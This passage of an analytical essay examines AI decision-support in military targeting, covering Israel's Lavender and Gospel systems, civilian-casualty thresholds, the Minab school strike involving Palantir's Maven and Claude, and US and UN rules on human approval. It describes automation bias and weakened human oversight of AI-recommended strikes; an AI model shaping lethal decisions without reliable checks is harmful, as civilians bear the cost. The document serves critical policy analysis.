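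Talbert uses Lavender as an example, while noting that the reporting on it is politically contested. The example fits only partly. An officer whom +972 Magazine calls A. said that the army bombed militants at home "as a first option" because they were easier to find there, so people had considered the alternatives and rejected them. The officer who later received the alert still did not see those alternatives, because the alert presented the policy as a fact about when a target was available.

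The problem would remain even if the Israeli military's account were entirely accurate. The IDF says that Gospel suggests objects for analysts to focus on, and that the analysts examine each suggestion independently. An analyst could examine every suggested building thoroughly and never learn which buildings the software had ranked lower, or why. Opinio Juris' *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (2026) argues that such systems restructure human judgement, partly because they filter and prioritise information so quickly.

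Human staffs also filter intelligence before it reaches a commander, and an overworked analyst can discard a useful report. But a commander can ask the analyst what they left out and sometimes get an answer. Talbert proposes that military doctrine require systems to show competing hypotheses, other targets or their own uncertainty in the decisions where choice matters most, even if this takes longer.

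### Numbers in place of a proportionality judgement

A preset limit on expected deaths can change judgement even when the target is correct and the commander can see every option. The approver checks only whether the estimate is below the limit, instead of asking whether the expected deaths are excessive in this case. The legal scholar Jessica Dorsey examines this change in *The erosion of humane judgement in targeting* (2026).

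Dorsey argues from the law that proportionality is a last safeguard and requires judgement that no formula can replace. A commander must first take all feasible precautions, such as waiting or using a smaller bomb, and only then consider whether the remaining harm would be excessive. A limit of 15 deaths can reverse this order. An attack expected to kill 12 people already seems acceptable, so the commander has less reason to look for a way to kill none.

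Dorsey thinks that numbers affect judgement partly through anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the first figure one sees. A commander who first reads an estimate of 12 deaths may adjust it too little when new information arrives. A limit can also anchor what seems normal, and if an army repeatedly accepts high figures, the level it considers acceptable may rise. An estimate of deaths also excludes displacement, psychological harm, lost livelihoods, and the later effects of destroying a water main.

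This way of thinking predates AI, as Dorsey shows with the example of Vietnam. The US military used the Hamlet Evaluation System to measure its progress in winning control of the countryside, with data on enemy presence and government control in each hamlet. Subjective and manipulated reports went into the system, so its statistics did not reflect what was happening on the ground. The underlying mistake was to rely on what could be measured and treat everything else as unimportant. Critics later named it the McNamara fallacy, after the US defence secretary Robert McNamara.

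US forces later adopted non-combatant casualty cut-off values, which set the number of expected civilian deaths above which a commander needed approval from a higher level. According to the military lawyer Geoffrey Corn, whom Dorsey cites, the values were never meant to define what was proportionate, only when a commander had to seek that approval. The Pentagon had dropped them from its doctrine by 2018, saying that they were ineffective. Dorsey argues that even a number meant only to prompt a higher-level review can become a standard for what is acceptable, and that AI makes this more likely because it produces estimates so quickly and makes them look precise.

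Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) similarly warns that protection for civilians may weaken as states substitute probabilities for legal assessment. By the officers' account, the limits in Gaza had this effect. They said that the army applied its limit for junior militants regardless of a man's rank, age or importance. One source had worked under the directive "Collateral Damage 5", which authorised strikes on every file with five or fewer expected civilian deaths. Another, who had served in earlier operations, said that a house with that rating did not always get approval in those operations.

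The Vietnamese example shows that bad data can mislead an army that trusts its statistics, but the Hamlet Evaluation System did not estimate the civilian harm of individual attacks, so it cannot show that numbers displace judgements of proportionality. Anchoring is a plausible mechanism, but Dorsey does not present an experiment in which commanders judged the same strikes with and without a limit on expected civilian deaths. Such an experiment would be fairly easy to run. If commanders who saw a limit of 15 approved more strikes with 12 expected deaths than commanders who saw no limit, the result would directly support Dorsey's argument.

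### The case for counting

Numbers can also make commanders notice civilians they would otherwise overlook. *Bad, mad, and cooked* (2022) describes Lewis's analysis, for a US naval research centre, of more than 2,000 incidents of civilian harm. Many occurred because intelligence could not keep up with civilians' movements. Lewis suggested that AI could alert a force to people passing through an area, or compare new images with those used for an earlier collateral damage estimate and report any change. A commander who sees the estimate rise from two to 14 just before a strike has a reason to stop.

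Software can already perform simpler checks. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Can AI Help Targeteers Curb Civilian Casualties?* describes a tool that searches the area around a proposed target for places on the US military's No Strike List, which records certain civilian facilities around the world. Commanders choose what other data it searches and can repeat the check several times. The tool could prevent a strike next to a clinic that everyone had overlooked, but it could also give false reassurance when a clinic is too new to be on any list.

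B.'s account of the first weeks gives some further support to counting. He said that officers at first attacked "almost without considering collateral damage" and that restrictions began a week later. When the limit fell to five, it stopped attacks. Several officers described the atmosphere as vengeful, so leaving each decision to an individual's judgement might have led to more deaths than a strict limit. Participants in the replica experiment who felt more vengeful also approved more strikes.

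How well a limit on expected civilian deaths protects civilians depends on how strikes below the limit are treated. Shereshevsky and the legal scholar Yuval Shany have considered a rule that would presume an AI-assisted strike to be illegal if its expected civilian harm exceeded a fixed threshold. Strikes below the threshold would still need an ordinary proportionality assessment, so even if the threshold were five deaths, a commander would have to justify a strike expected to kill four civilians. "Collateral Damage 5", as the source described it, authorised every strike below the number, so the commander would already have permission for that strike.

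Dorsey does not reject numbers either, and recommends that armed forces compare the harm they estimated before an attack with the harm it caused, using the same measures for both, and correct their methods when the two differ. That requires counting harm more carefully than most armies do now.

People have also accepted high civilian losses without AI. In 2002, the Israeli air force dropped a one-ton bomb on the home of Salah Shehade, the head of Hamas's military wing. According to +972 Magazine, it killed him, his wife, his daughter and 14 other civilians, 11 of them children. After a public outcry, the army used a much smaller bomb against a meeting of Hamas leaders in 2003, and they escaped. In 2014, still before Gospel's first operational use, Israeli attacks on family homes killed 606 people. The highest reported limits on civilian deaths in the 2023 war applied to strikes on senior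 commanders, whom the army had long been able to identify without Lavender.

These cases show that armies can set lax limits without AI, but AI may still have made a difference in 2023. B. said that before the war Israel did not routinely track junior militants and did not know who they were. An army can kill many people under a permissive limit for junior militants only if it can find many such militants, and the officers said that Lavender made this possible. Shereshevsky considers it an open question whether such a war would be much less destructive without these systems. How having more targets affects military restraint is a separate issue for the rules on AI-recommended attacks.

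### Records that would settle the disputes

Nadibaidze and colleagues point out that it is difficult to establish AI's exact role in a particular attack without privileged access. Someone with access to the Israeli military's files could answer several of the disputed questions, if the files are complete.

The share of nominations that reviewers rejected would be the simplest evidence of whether they examined targets independently, as the military claims, or merely approved the people Lavender flagged. Mere approval would be hard to reconcile with a rejection rate of a third, as would independent examination with a rate of one in a thousand. Time records would show whether 20 seconds was typical or one officer's habit during the worst weeks. They would also show whether the voice check was the whole review or followed someone else's work, in which case a short final check could be reasonable.

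Records of the test that found 90% accuracy would show who checked the results, what they counted as affiliation with Hamas, and whether they used any evidence that Lavender had not. Records of changes to the score required for an attack would show how often commanders lowered it and how many people they added to the pool of targets each time. Comparing target files with the names of the dead would show how far the estimates of civilian harm were wrong and whether officers corrected them.

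Investigators would learn much less from approval records about the options that software removed. To examine those options, they would need the rankings and data as they stood on the night of an attack, to see whether the targeted man had been alone on a road six hours earlier and whether anyone could have known this.

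## The strike on the school in Minab, Iran

Military investigators examined one American strike with the kind of access that could settle the disputes over Gaza. On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US and Israeli war against Iran, two Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school and its grounds in Minab, a town in southern Iran. They killed more than 150 people, most of them children. The Pentagon has not published the investigators' report, so public accounts of its findings come from officials who spoke anonymously to journalists, mainly for a Bloomberg investigation in September 2026.

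An AI decision-support system reportedly recommended the school for attack while American records still classed it as a facility of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, a branch of Iran's armed forces. People in the laboratory experiments could compare a machine's wrong answer with what they saw or remembered, but in Minab the software and its users apparently relied on the same wrong record. This makes it hard to tell how much of the failure was due to deference to a machine.

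### The strike and the death toll

*Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026) reports that the school stood fewer than 100 yards from an IRGC naval base and had once been inside the base's perimeter. The New York Times (2026) concluded from satellite images, social media posts and verified videos that a precision strike damaged the school at around the same time as the attacks on the base. The missiles therefore probably hit the building that planners had chosen. Human Rights Watch (2026) reports that officers at US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, had created the strike coordinates from outdated data supplied by the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA).

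Counts of the dead differ. Kalinin's *Провал разведки и технологий* (2026), an article in the Ukrainian magazine Focus about Bloomberg's investigation, gives Bloomberg's figures. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) gives those of a UN fact-finding mission. Human Rights Watch's article gives the figure from Iranian authorities, and Cohen's CNN report, *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*, gives the one from state media.

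| Who gave the figures | People killed | Children among them |
|---|---|---|
| Bloomberg | more than 150 | at least 123 |
| UN fact-finding mission | 157 | 123 |
| Iranian authorities | at least 175 | |
| Iranian state media | 182 | 168 |

Airwars (2026), in an assessment last updated on 8 October, also counts at least 157 dead, and at least 95 wounded. Livingstone's article gives 168 as the total, while state media give it as the number of children alone, so some reports may have confused the two. In a US Senate letter (2026), 25 senators use the figure of 175 and say the strike would be the US military's largest civilian casualty incident since 1991.

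The United States has not formally accepted responsibility. Admiral Brad Cooper, who heads Central Command, testified only that the incident "correlated" with an American attack. But Cohen's sources say that within a week the military had completed two stages of damage assessment, which indicated that the United States had hit the school. President Donald Trump at first suggested that Iran was to blame, and in July he doubted that any report could be conclusive.

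### What Maven does and how it saves time

The Maven Smart System, made by Palantir, is the Pentagon's main software for planning strikes. According to Kalinin, it combines data from more than 150 sources. Albergotti (2026) writes in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* that officers can plan a strike by clicking and dragging in this single program, which can suggest targets, help rank them, and compare the fuel and munitions that different attacks would need. Language models such as Anthropic's Claude scan and summarise documents for it.

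*AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) cites senior US officials who said the Pentagon relied on Maven to identify top-priority targets and help choose the weapons. Accounts of Claude's role conflict. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* reports that Claude, embedded in Maven, suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. The New York Times reports that Claude does not directly create targets but works with Maven to identify points of interest for intelligence officers. The Times account is more specific about how the work was divided, and in it people do more of the work.

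According to Albergotti, the software cuts hours or days of work to minutes. EconoTimes, citing Bloomberg, describes a similar reduction in the time needed to prepare lists of proposed targets. Part of the saving presumably comes from having the intelligence, the map and the list of available weapons in one place, so staff no longer have to move information between programs. The software's suggestions also save time, because an officer who starts from a ranked list does not have to search the whole database.

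*Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026) reports that US forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, an average of one every 86 seconds. Planners had prepared much of the target list beforehand, so this average does not show how long they spent deciding on each target. The Pentagon has not published how long anyone spent on the Minab file.

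If a target list that used to take three hours takes three minutes, one officer can do the work of 60. The people who run the headquarters then decide whether the other 59 check the targets, help produce 60 times as many, or are no longer needed. In the Iran campaign, they seem to have used much of the time saved to produce more targets.

### How the school stayed on the target list

The error existed years before anyone used Maven to plan this war. Reader Supported News' *Trump Relied on Unverified Intelligence to Blame Iran for Deadly School Strike* quotes a former senior defence official, who said that specialised analysts designate buildings as targets years in advance, with several layers of oversight, but may not look at them again until someone considers a strike.

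In satellite images from 2013, the school and the base are in one compound. *US Commanders ‘Bypassed Warnings’ on School Massacre* (Reed, 2026) cites CNN's reporting that by 2016 a fence separated them and the school had its own entrance. Erfan describes a 2018 image that shows brightly painted walls, a soccer pitch and playground markings. In 2019 an analyst noticed that the site seemed to have become a school and recorded this in a digital tool. The tool was not connected to the authoritative database that planners used to develop strike targets, so the database's entry for the site did not change.

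The U.S. Senate letter cites press reports that the military reviewed the site several more times in later years without correcting the database. In another letter, one of the same senators wrote that the school "continued to be revalidated as a legitimate military target" (Kaine, 2026). Each review may have made the entry look more trustworthy to the next reviewer, although none seems to have brought in new evidence. Repeated approval provides little assurance if every reviewer relies on the same information.

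In the last weeks before the war, senior Pentagon officials pressed junior officers for targets, according to CNN's sources. Newswav's *Old intelligence and AI?* reports that hundreds of new locations went onto the potential target lists in those weeks, which left analysts with far more to review. Yuan (2026), retelling CNN's report for the Chinese state news agency Xinhua in *知情人士：美袭击伊朗女校因指挥官忽视情报过时警告*, writes that analysts first updated the records of mobile targets, such as missile launchers and aircraft, which posed the most immediate threat to US forces. They did not get to many of the fixed targets, and some of those records were ten years old.

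The military keeps target records in the Modernized Integrated Database (MIDB), which dates from the 1980s, and in its newer replacement, MARS. Both carried warnings that the information on Iranian targets needed updating before anyone used it. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) adds that the warnings were inside the platform the Pentagon uses to develop targets. Two of CNN's sources said that senior commanders bypassed them for "expediency", because they did not want to delay the target lists.

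It made sense to update the mobile targets first, because a launcher can be somewhere else by evening. A strike on a fixed building can usually wait, so commanders could have kept every fixed target with an old record off the first day's list until someone had checked a new image. There may have been a military reason to hit the naval base at once, since its boats could put to sea, but that was a reason to check the base sooner. The senators note that the administration had spent weeks planning the war.

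Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had also ordered cuts of roughly 90% to the Pentagon teams that work on reducing civilian harm, Erfan reports, citing Bloomberg's investigation. This left fewer than 20 people doing that work in the whole department. The team at Central Command went from ten people to one, and no one on it reviewed the Minab site before the strike.

If a specialist needs about half an hour, which is a guess, to look for signs of civilian use at one site, then 1,000 sites take 500 hours. Ten people working ten hours a day could finish in five days, while one person would need 50. Checking every planned target was therefore probably feasible before the cuts and certainly wasn't afterwards, though a team of ten might still have missed the school or spent its time on other sites.

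The last reported failure concerns Maven, which some Central Command personnel expected to detect outdated or contradictory intelligence by itself, according to Kalinin's account of what participants in the investigation told Bloomberg. It did not detect the problem at Minab. If the report is right, some of the people who might have checked the age of the intelligence believed the software was doing so.

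### What the approving officer could have seen

The Pentagon has not named the officer who approved the strike or described what was on that officer's screen. Albergotti, writing in March, argues that reviewers had little reason to doubt the target. By his account, people recheck planned targets in the 24 to 48 hours before a strike, and if they notice an anomaly, they normally have computer vision software compare old and new images. A reviewer with an outdated file and no older picture would have seen some buildings beside a naval base, as the file led them to expect.

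CNN's July reports weaken that defence considerably. The stale entry apparently came with a warning that it was not current, and a reviewer who saw that warning would have known that the file was no longer good evidence of what the building was. The warning did not reveal that there was a school, but it gave a reason to check, and there was plenty of evidence of the school to find. Yuan mentions an image from December 2025, less than three months before the strike, that apparently shows many people playing in the school's yard. Air Force Times, citing a Reuters investigation, reports that the school had its own website and was active on social media, and Albergotti notes that it also appeared in Iranian business listings.

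The warning may have been easy to disregard because it applied to so many sites. If both databases marked the Iranian records in general as needing an update, then Minab had the same mark as hundreds of other sites, most of which probably were still military, and an officer would have learned little about Minab from it. A warning that a record is old is also much less alarming than a warning that the latest image shows a playground. This may explain why commanders bypassed the warnings, but it does not excuse their doing so, because a warning that covers the whole list is a reason to check the whole list or shorten it.

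Whoever approved the list may not have seen these warnings. A senior commander with a thousand targets relies on the staff to report problems, and the officials who bypassed the warnings may not have passed them on. Even then, the commander could have asked, without knowing anything about AI, how old the newest picture of each fixed target was and how many records the staff had not refreshed.

The outdated record also kept commanders from facing a moral choice. A commander who knew that a school stood 100 yards from the base would have had to estimate the harm to the children in it, and could have attacked at night, when they were at home. Anyone who believed the file had no reason to consider either. Somebody did decide to accept old intelligence in exchange for speed. That was a judgement about how much certainty is enough when lives are at stake, and it seems to have been made for a whole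 list of targets at once, without anyone picturing the people who might be living or studying there.

### AI's part in the error

Claims about AI's part in the strike rest on very different amounts of evidence.

| Claim | Support |
|---|---|
| US missiles hit the school | Visual evidence and the military's own early assessments |
| US records still classed the site as an IRGC facility | Officials quoted by several news organisations |
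| US forces used Maven to prioritise targets in Iran | Senior US officials |
| Maven recommended the school site | People involved in the internal review, speaking to Bloomberg |
| Some staff expected Maven to catch old intelligence | The same people |
| Staff would have caught the error if they had not had Maven | Inference only |

Maven counts as a cause of the deaths only if the last claim is true, and that claim is the hardest to establish. If a clerk had compiled the list by hand from the same database, the school would still have been on it. The old entry is therefore enough to explain why the site became a target, without any mistake by the software. Officials told The New York Times in March that new technology was an unlikely cause and that a common human error was more likely.

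AI could still have made the error harder to catch. A clerk could not have prepared a thousand targets in the time available, so an army without Maven might have attacked fewer sites on the first day and examined each for longer. Staff also reportedly believed that Maven would compare every entry with recent satellite pictures, which they would not have assumed of a clerk. This belief is a form of automation bias that can lead to errors of omission. Maven gave no alert. The target databases did contain alerts, but commanders bypassed them, and staff may still have been waiting for Maven to warn them.

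The evidence that personnel believed the computer was doing the check is thin. It comes from unnamed people involved in the review, who said that "some" believed this. It is not public how many did, or whether any of them handled the Minab file. People under the same pressure might have skipped the check anyway, as apparently happened in Gaza, where officers described superiors shouting for more targets. Someone who skips a check for lack of time may also say afterwards that they thought the computer was doing it, which is a more comfortable explanation.

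The headline of Erfan's article, in which the Pentagon "blames AI", goes well beyond the findings of the investigation, which listed reliance on AI as one of several contributing failures. Albergotti errs in the other direction. He calls the early suspicion of AI simply wrong and argues that AI would have been unlikely to make this mistake, since an internet search or a closer look at the imagery could have prevented it. The second point is plausible if someone has told the system to search. But Bloomberg's sources later said that an AI system had recommended the site and given no warning.

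Palantir told Bloomberg that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies" and that no evidence shows its software was at fault. This may accurately describe what the company had agreed to provide. It also suggests that Palantir did not consider checking the intelligence part of its product, while some users thought it was. This misunderstanding can arise even if the software works as designed, and an army can correct it only by telling its officers plainly what the system does not check.

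The investigators' report might resolve some of this, if it becomes public. An officer from outside Central Command submitted the findings in April. A US official told Cohen that they had been delayed since then because the failures went back years, involved several layers and needed further examination. According to EconoTimes, Bloomberg reported on 15 October that senior Pentagon officials planned to withhold the findings until after the midterm elections. As of 23 October, the Pentagon had not announced a release date.

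### A human decision and a possible war crime

David Petraeus, a retired general who once led Central Command, said on 23 October that AI had helped with the targeting but that he believed a person made the final decision. EconoTimes presents this as his own assessment, which is almost certainly right. Pentagon officials also insist that Maven does not select targets independently, and Bloomberg did not report that the software ordered or carried out the attack.

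His statement rules out a machine that fired by itself, but it does not show that the human decision was a good safeguard. Analysts designated the site, reviewers revalidated it, staff prepared the list and the commander approved it, so there was a human in the loop at several stages. The only person known to have questioned the entry, the 2019 analyst, had no part in the decision to strike.

EconoTimes reports that the UN fact-finding mission found "reasonable grounds" for thinking that the United States had committed a war crime by attacking a civilian object. A criminal court would require a higher standard of proof to convict. The Asser Institute's *Three questions regarding the US' strike on the Minab school in Iran* explains that an attack is a war crime if the attacker wilfully directs it at civilians or civilian objects, or launches it indiscriminately, and that intent and knowledge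 are notoriously hard to prove. If the attackers sincerely thought the building belonged to the navy, they did not intend to attack a school.

A breach of the duty to take precautions, which includes feasible checks on a target, is much easier to argue. The Asser Institute sees massive intelligence failures and serious violations of that duty. The warnings in the databases suggest that commanders knew verification was missing, and the images and the website suggest that it was feasible. Reed quotes the law professor Adil Haque, who called the decision to proceed on such old intelligence "inexcusable". A prosecutor might go further and argue that bypassing a warning shows a willingness to hit civilians, but being willing to run a risk is not the same as intending the result, and courts would have to decide whether that willingness is enough.

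Relying on AI is not much of an excuse for any of the individuals involved, whatever a court might decide about them. An officer who relied on Maven to identify which records were outdated would have to explain why doing so was reasonable when the databases carried warnings.

### More AI as the remedy

Central Command responded by using more AI. *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026), The Yeshiva World's summary of a Bloomberg report, says that Central Command, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir made dozens of changes to the Maven system. Maven can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag anomalies and inconsistencies, and help analysts judge whether a building is in military or civilian use. The military has also added more open-source information about civilian activity near targets and tightened its procedures for refreshing planned targets before anyone authorises a strike.

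Erfan takes the new features as a sign that Palantir has fixed the gap it denied responsibility for. They suggest that Maven previously lacked such a check or had only a weak one. But they do not show that this gap was why nobody noticed the school, because a company can add a useful feature after an accident it did not cause.

There is a good case for using AI to improve oversight of targeting. Nearly everything needed to identify the school was already available in pictures or on the internet, and software can search such material for every target on a list without fatigue. Summers (2026), in *The AI-Assisted Strategic Own Goal in the Kill Chain*, argues that Western armed forces cannot keep their present form of human oversight while choosing targets at machine speed. He wants them to redesign oversight and use the same technology to improve it.

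An invented example shows the possible benefit. Suppose a list of 1,000 buildings includes ten that are really civilian, and the software flags eight of those ten and 5% of the others. Analysts then have about 58 buildings to examine. At half an hour each, this takes 29 hours instead of 500 for the whole list, so even a badly understaffed team could finish in a few days. Two civilian buildings would remain among the 942 that the software did not flag.

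The danger is that staff stop looking at those 942. The table continues the example, assuming that people without the software would have found six of the ten civilian buildings.

| Who checks the list | Civilian buildings found, out of 10 |
|---|---|
| Staff alone | 6 |
| Software and staff, with unrelated errors | about 9 |
| Software alone, using fresh evidence | 8 |
| Software alone, relying mainly on the old records | 3 |

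In the bottom row, an army that trusts its new checking tool does worse than one without it. Officers would not easily notice, because the software would still flag some buildings and appear to be working. Before the strike, some staff reportedly trusted Maven to catch old intelligence when it had no reliable check for it. They would have more reason to trust it now that it has one.

More flags also wouldn't stop commanders from bypassing them. In February the warnings existed, but the people in charge wanted the list sooner. A more specific alert, with a picture of a playground, would be harder to ignore than a note that a record is old. But if the software flags 58 buildings on the eve of a war and 50 of them turn out to be military, a commander in a hurry may decide that the tool is a nuisance. A rule against attacking fixed targets without a recent, dated image would have kept the school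 off the list until someone looked, and it requires no AI. It would also have slowed the opening attack, which is presumably why speed took priority.

The remedy is harder to judge because the investigation is secret. Cohen's sources said Central Command "locked down" the interviews with those involved, so that only a handful of officers could read them, although commanders still launching strikes could have used them to avoid similar mistakes. They also said Central Command had not ordered the DIA's usual in-depth review of the intelligence. A US official replied that the independent investigation was meant to replace that review. In the experiment by Love and colleagues, people discounted a bad adviser only after feedback had shown them its errors. Officers who approve Maven's recommendations need feedback on Maven's errors.

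Some defence officials and outside experts still worry that outdated intelligence could cause another such strike, The Yeshiva World reports. One reason is that Maven cannot correct the military's authoritative databases. Someone who sees its alert about a school can remove the building from that day's list, but the database will still show the next planner a military facility unless a person also corrects the record. After an analyst spotted the school in Minab in 2019, the record likewise went uncorrected.

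## Rules on human approval of AI-recommended attacks

The main American policy on human judgement in the use of weapons, Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, sets no standard for reviewing a target that software has recommended. Congress spent much of 2026 working on bills that could change this. The international texts are either voluntary or drafts about autonomous weapons. For now, the approver's binding duties come mostly from international humanitarian law, which requires attackers to verify targets but doesn't specify how to check an AI's advice.

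### What the American directive covers

The Pentagon issued the directive in November 2012 to reduce the likelihood of failures that could lead to unintended attacks. According to the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), such failures include coding errors, enemy cyber attacks and problems in how people and machines interact. The directive covers both autonomous weapons and semi-autonomous ones, which attack only targets that a person has selected. For example, a missile that homes in on a ship chosen by its operator is semi-autonomous.

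The US Defense Department's directive on autonomy in weapon systems requires autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* (Garamone, 2023) reports that people who authorise or operate these weapons must take appropriate care and follow the law of war, treaties, safety rules and rules of engagement. The weapons must also work as intended, stay within a set area and allow someone to stop them. The 2023 revision lengthened the directive from 15 to 24 pages and added a flowchart and a working group, but Breaking Defense found no major new limits in it.

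For a semi-autonomous weapon, the directive mostly takes the choice of target as given. Its tests check whether the missile hits the target a person selected, not how that person selected it. The missiles in Minab probably hit the building planners had chosen, so a weapon can work exactly as the directive requires and still destroy a school.

Brianna Rosen and Bill Anderson-Samways, who wrote the IAPS memo, think this gap exists because policymakers have paid little attention to decision-support systems, mistakenly assuming that human judgement is preserved if a person still decides. The software shapes that person's decision through what it presents and how it ranks it. If its data are corrupt or out of date, someone can formally authorise an attack based on the error. Rosen and Anderson-Samways expect the room for human oversight to shrink as these systems improve, and want the Pentagon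 to extend the directive to cover them.

The argument that a gap exists is convincing, but such a rule would need a workable limit on which tools it covers. In the fictional case of Christo, the translation program recommended nothing, but its output triggered the emergency procedure. A rule limited to software that nominates targets would not cover that program, while a rule for everything that influences an attack might cover maps and weather forecasts.

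### Revisions and bills in 2026

On 5 June 2026, President Trump signed a memorandum, NSPM-11, that gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive and ordered annual reviews after that, according to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*. The deadline was 3 September, but the Pentagon does not appear to have published an update by early December.

The memorandum also required the armed forces and intelligence agencies to adopt AI faster and reversed several Biden administration oversight requirements, according to DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026). In a letter to Defense Secretary Hegseth, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) worried that a hurried rewrite of the directive might shorten testing or limit commanders' ability to use their judgement. The order to update it does not by itself show whether the new version will be stricter or looser.

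The Pentagon's directive probably still required appropriate human judgement, its central requirement, in summer 2026. Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) described the requirement as part of the directive at that time, although Human Rights Watch's *US Military's Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026) says that a January memo on AI "apparently removed" it. In January, Hegseth ordered a policy requiring AI suppliers to accept "any lawful use" of their models. The Arms Control Association took this to imply that the department would reassess its earlier restraints.

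The House Armed Services Committee's version of the annual defence bill for 2027 would make the Pentagon write or revise guidelines for AI systems that "support, recommend, or materially influence operational decisions" on the use of force. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning* quotes Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute calling this a "big change". The requirement would close the gap that Rosen and Anderson-Samways describe, although the Pentagon would still decide how strict the guidelines were.

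The Senate committee's version would put the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" into law for autonomous weapons and military AI. Systems would need a way for people to intervene, and the military would have to keep records of the data and logic behind target selection. The committee also urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology. The Pentagon's operational test office would check that systems work in realistic conditions, but the Pentagon's budget request would cut that office's funding by two thirds.

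Cooper and Burke (2026) report in *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* that the full House and the Senate committee had passed their versions of the 2027 defense authorization act by mid-October. The act was still a bill on 8 December, the date on the text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026). Axios' *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons* (2026) describes a separate bipartisan House bill from July that would ensure a human makes the final decision when the US military uses lethal force. Most AI-recommended strikes already meet that condition, so the bill would probably change little for an officer who approves them.

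The previous year's defence act did become law, but on this subject it mainly requires study. It set up a steering committee on the future of military AI. DefenseScoop (2025) reports that the Pentagon must assess in its strategy how AI affects commanders' oversight and whether people can override the AI.

### "Human judgement" and "human control"

Campaigners for stricter rules usually ask for "meaningful human control", while the United States prefers "appropriate levels of human judgment". Neither phrase has an agreed definition. Broadly, control suggests that a person can steer or stop a system while it operates, whereas judgement can also be exercised earlier, for instance when a commander decides where and for how long a weapon may search.

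In *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading*, Lauren Kahn (2025) defends the American wording with the example of the F/A-18 fighter. Pilots keep their hands off the stick during a catapult launch from an aircraft carrier because the flight computer sets the angle more reliably than they can. The pilot remains responsible, but taking direct control would make a crash more likely. Kahn concludes that putting a human in the loop creates a false sense of security, and that armed forces should design training and procedures around the errors people actually make.

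The example works well for flying, where the right result is clear and engineers have tested the computer against it many times. A proportionality decision has no such test. But the American phrase suits decision-support systems in one respect, because it raises the harder question of whether the officer exercised judgement. An officer who must press a button before anything happens has complete control over the strike, even if they approve it without thinking.

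### Voluntary principles and a draft on weapons

The United States launched the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in 2023 as a set of non-binding principles. The declaration calls on states to train the people who use or approve military AI so that they understand its limits and are less prone to automation bias. It applies to military AI in general, including decision-support systems, so it covers an officer who approves a target that such a system nominates. It doesn't specify what the training should contain or how a state should show that the training works.

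A UN expert group has been negotiating a text on lethal autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. Kahn notes that this draft also refers to automation bias. However, Dorsey (2025), in *Proportionality under Pressure*, quotes the draft definition of November 2024, which covers systems that select and engage a target "without intervention by a human user". An officer's approval of a strike is such an intervention, so Gospel, Lavender and Maven fall outside the definition when a person makes the final decision.

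The draft has no legal force unless states adopt it as part of an agreement. The group works by consensus, so a single state can block an agreement. The group was due to report to a conference of the convention's members in late 2026, and it appears to have produced no binding agreement so far. States also discussed military AI more broadly at informal UN exchanges in June 2026, and Human Rights Watch wrote its briefing for those exchanges.

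| Text | Does it cover software that only recommends? | Legal force in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Directive 3000.09 | No | Binds the US military, but the Pentagon can rewrite it |
| House committee's text | Yes | None yet |
| Political Declaration | Yes | Voluntary |
| UN draft on autonomous weapons | No | None |
| International humanitarian law | Yes, through the attacker's general duties | Binding, with no specific rule on AI advice |

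### The September hearing and the case for speed

On 16 September 2026, witnesses told members of Congress that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over AI-enabled decisions. Their main concern, according to the headline of Oliverio (2026), *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*, was that people may be unable to check targets as fast as software produces them. The Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, a House body that does not write legislation, held the hearing. Its notice, *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), lists five witnesses, from Amnesty International, Human Rights Watch, two policy institutes and a university ethics centre. None represented the Pentagon or a company that makes targeting software. Their warning fits the accounts from Gaza, but it is expert opinion and includes no new measurements of how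 approvers behave.

Defence officials reply that a person already decides. Newswav's *Congress calls for oversight following reports US military is using AI* quotes Admiral Cooper of Central Command as saying during the Iran campaign that "humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot". David Deptula, a retired general who planned the air campaign in the 1991 Gulf War, told Task & Purpose that the critical distinction is between AI that supports the chain of decisions leading to a strike and AI that controls it. Rosen and Anderson-Samways would say that this distinction does not hold when the AI's support determines which options a commander sees.

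The military case for speed is serious. *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) sets it out, even though ARI, the advocacy group that published it, wants limits on such weapons. In combat, each side observes, works out what is happening, decides and acts. The side that completes this cycle faster can strike a missile launcher before it fires or moves. Some of the time saved comes from work that required little judgement. The Pentagon's chief AI officer, Cameron Stanley, said that staff used to move detections by hand between eight or nine systems, a job that Maven now does in one, according to the broadcaster KTVZ. Hegseth has told senators that the United States has to stay ahead in AI, including in "targeting cycles" (Good Morning America, *As US military goes full speed ahead on AI*, 2026).

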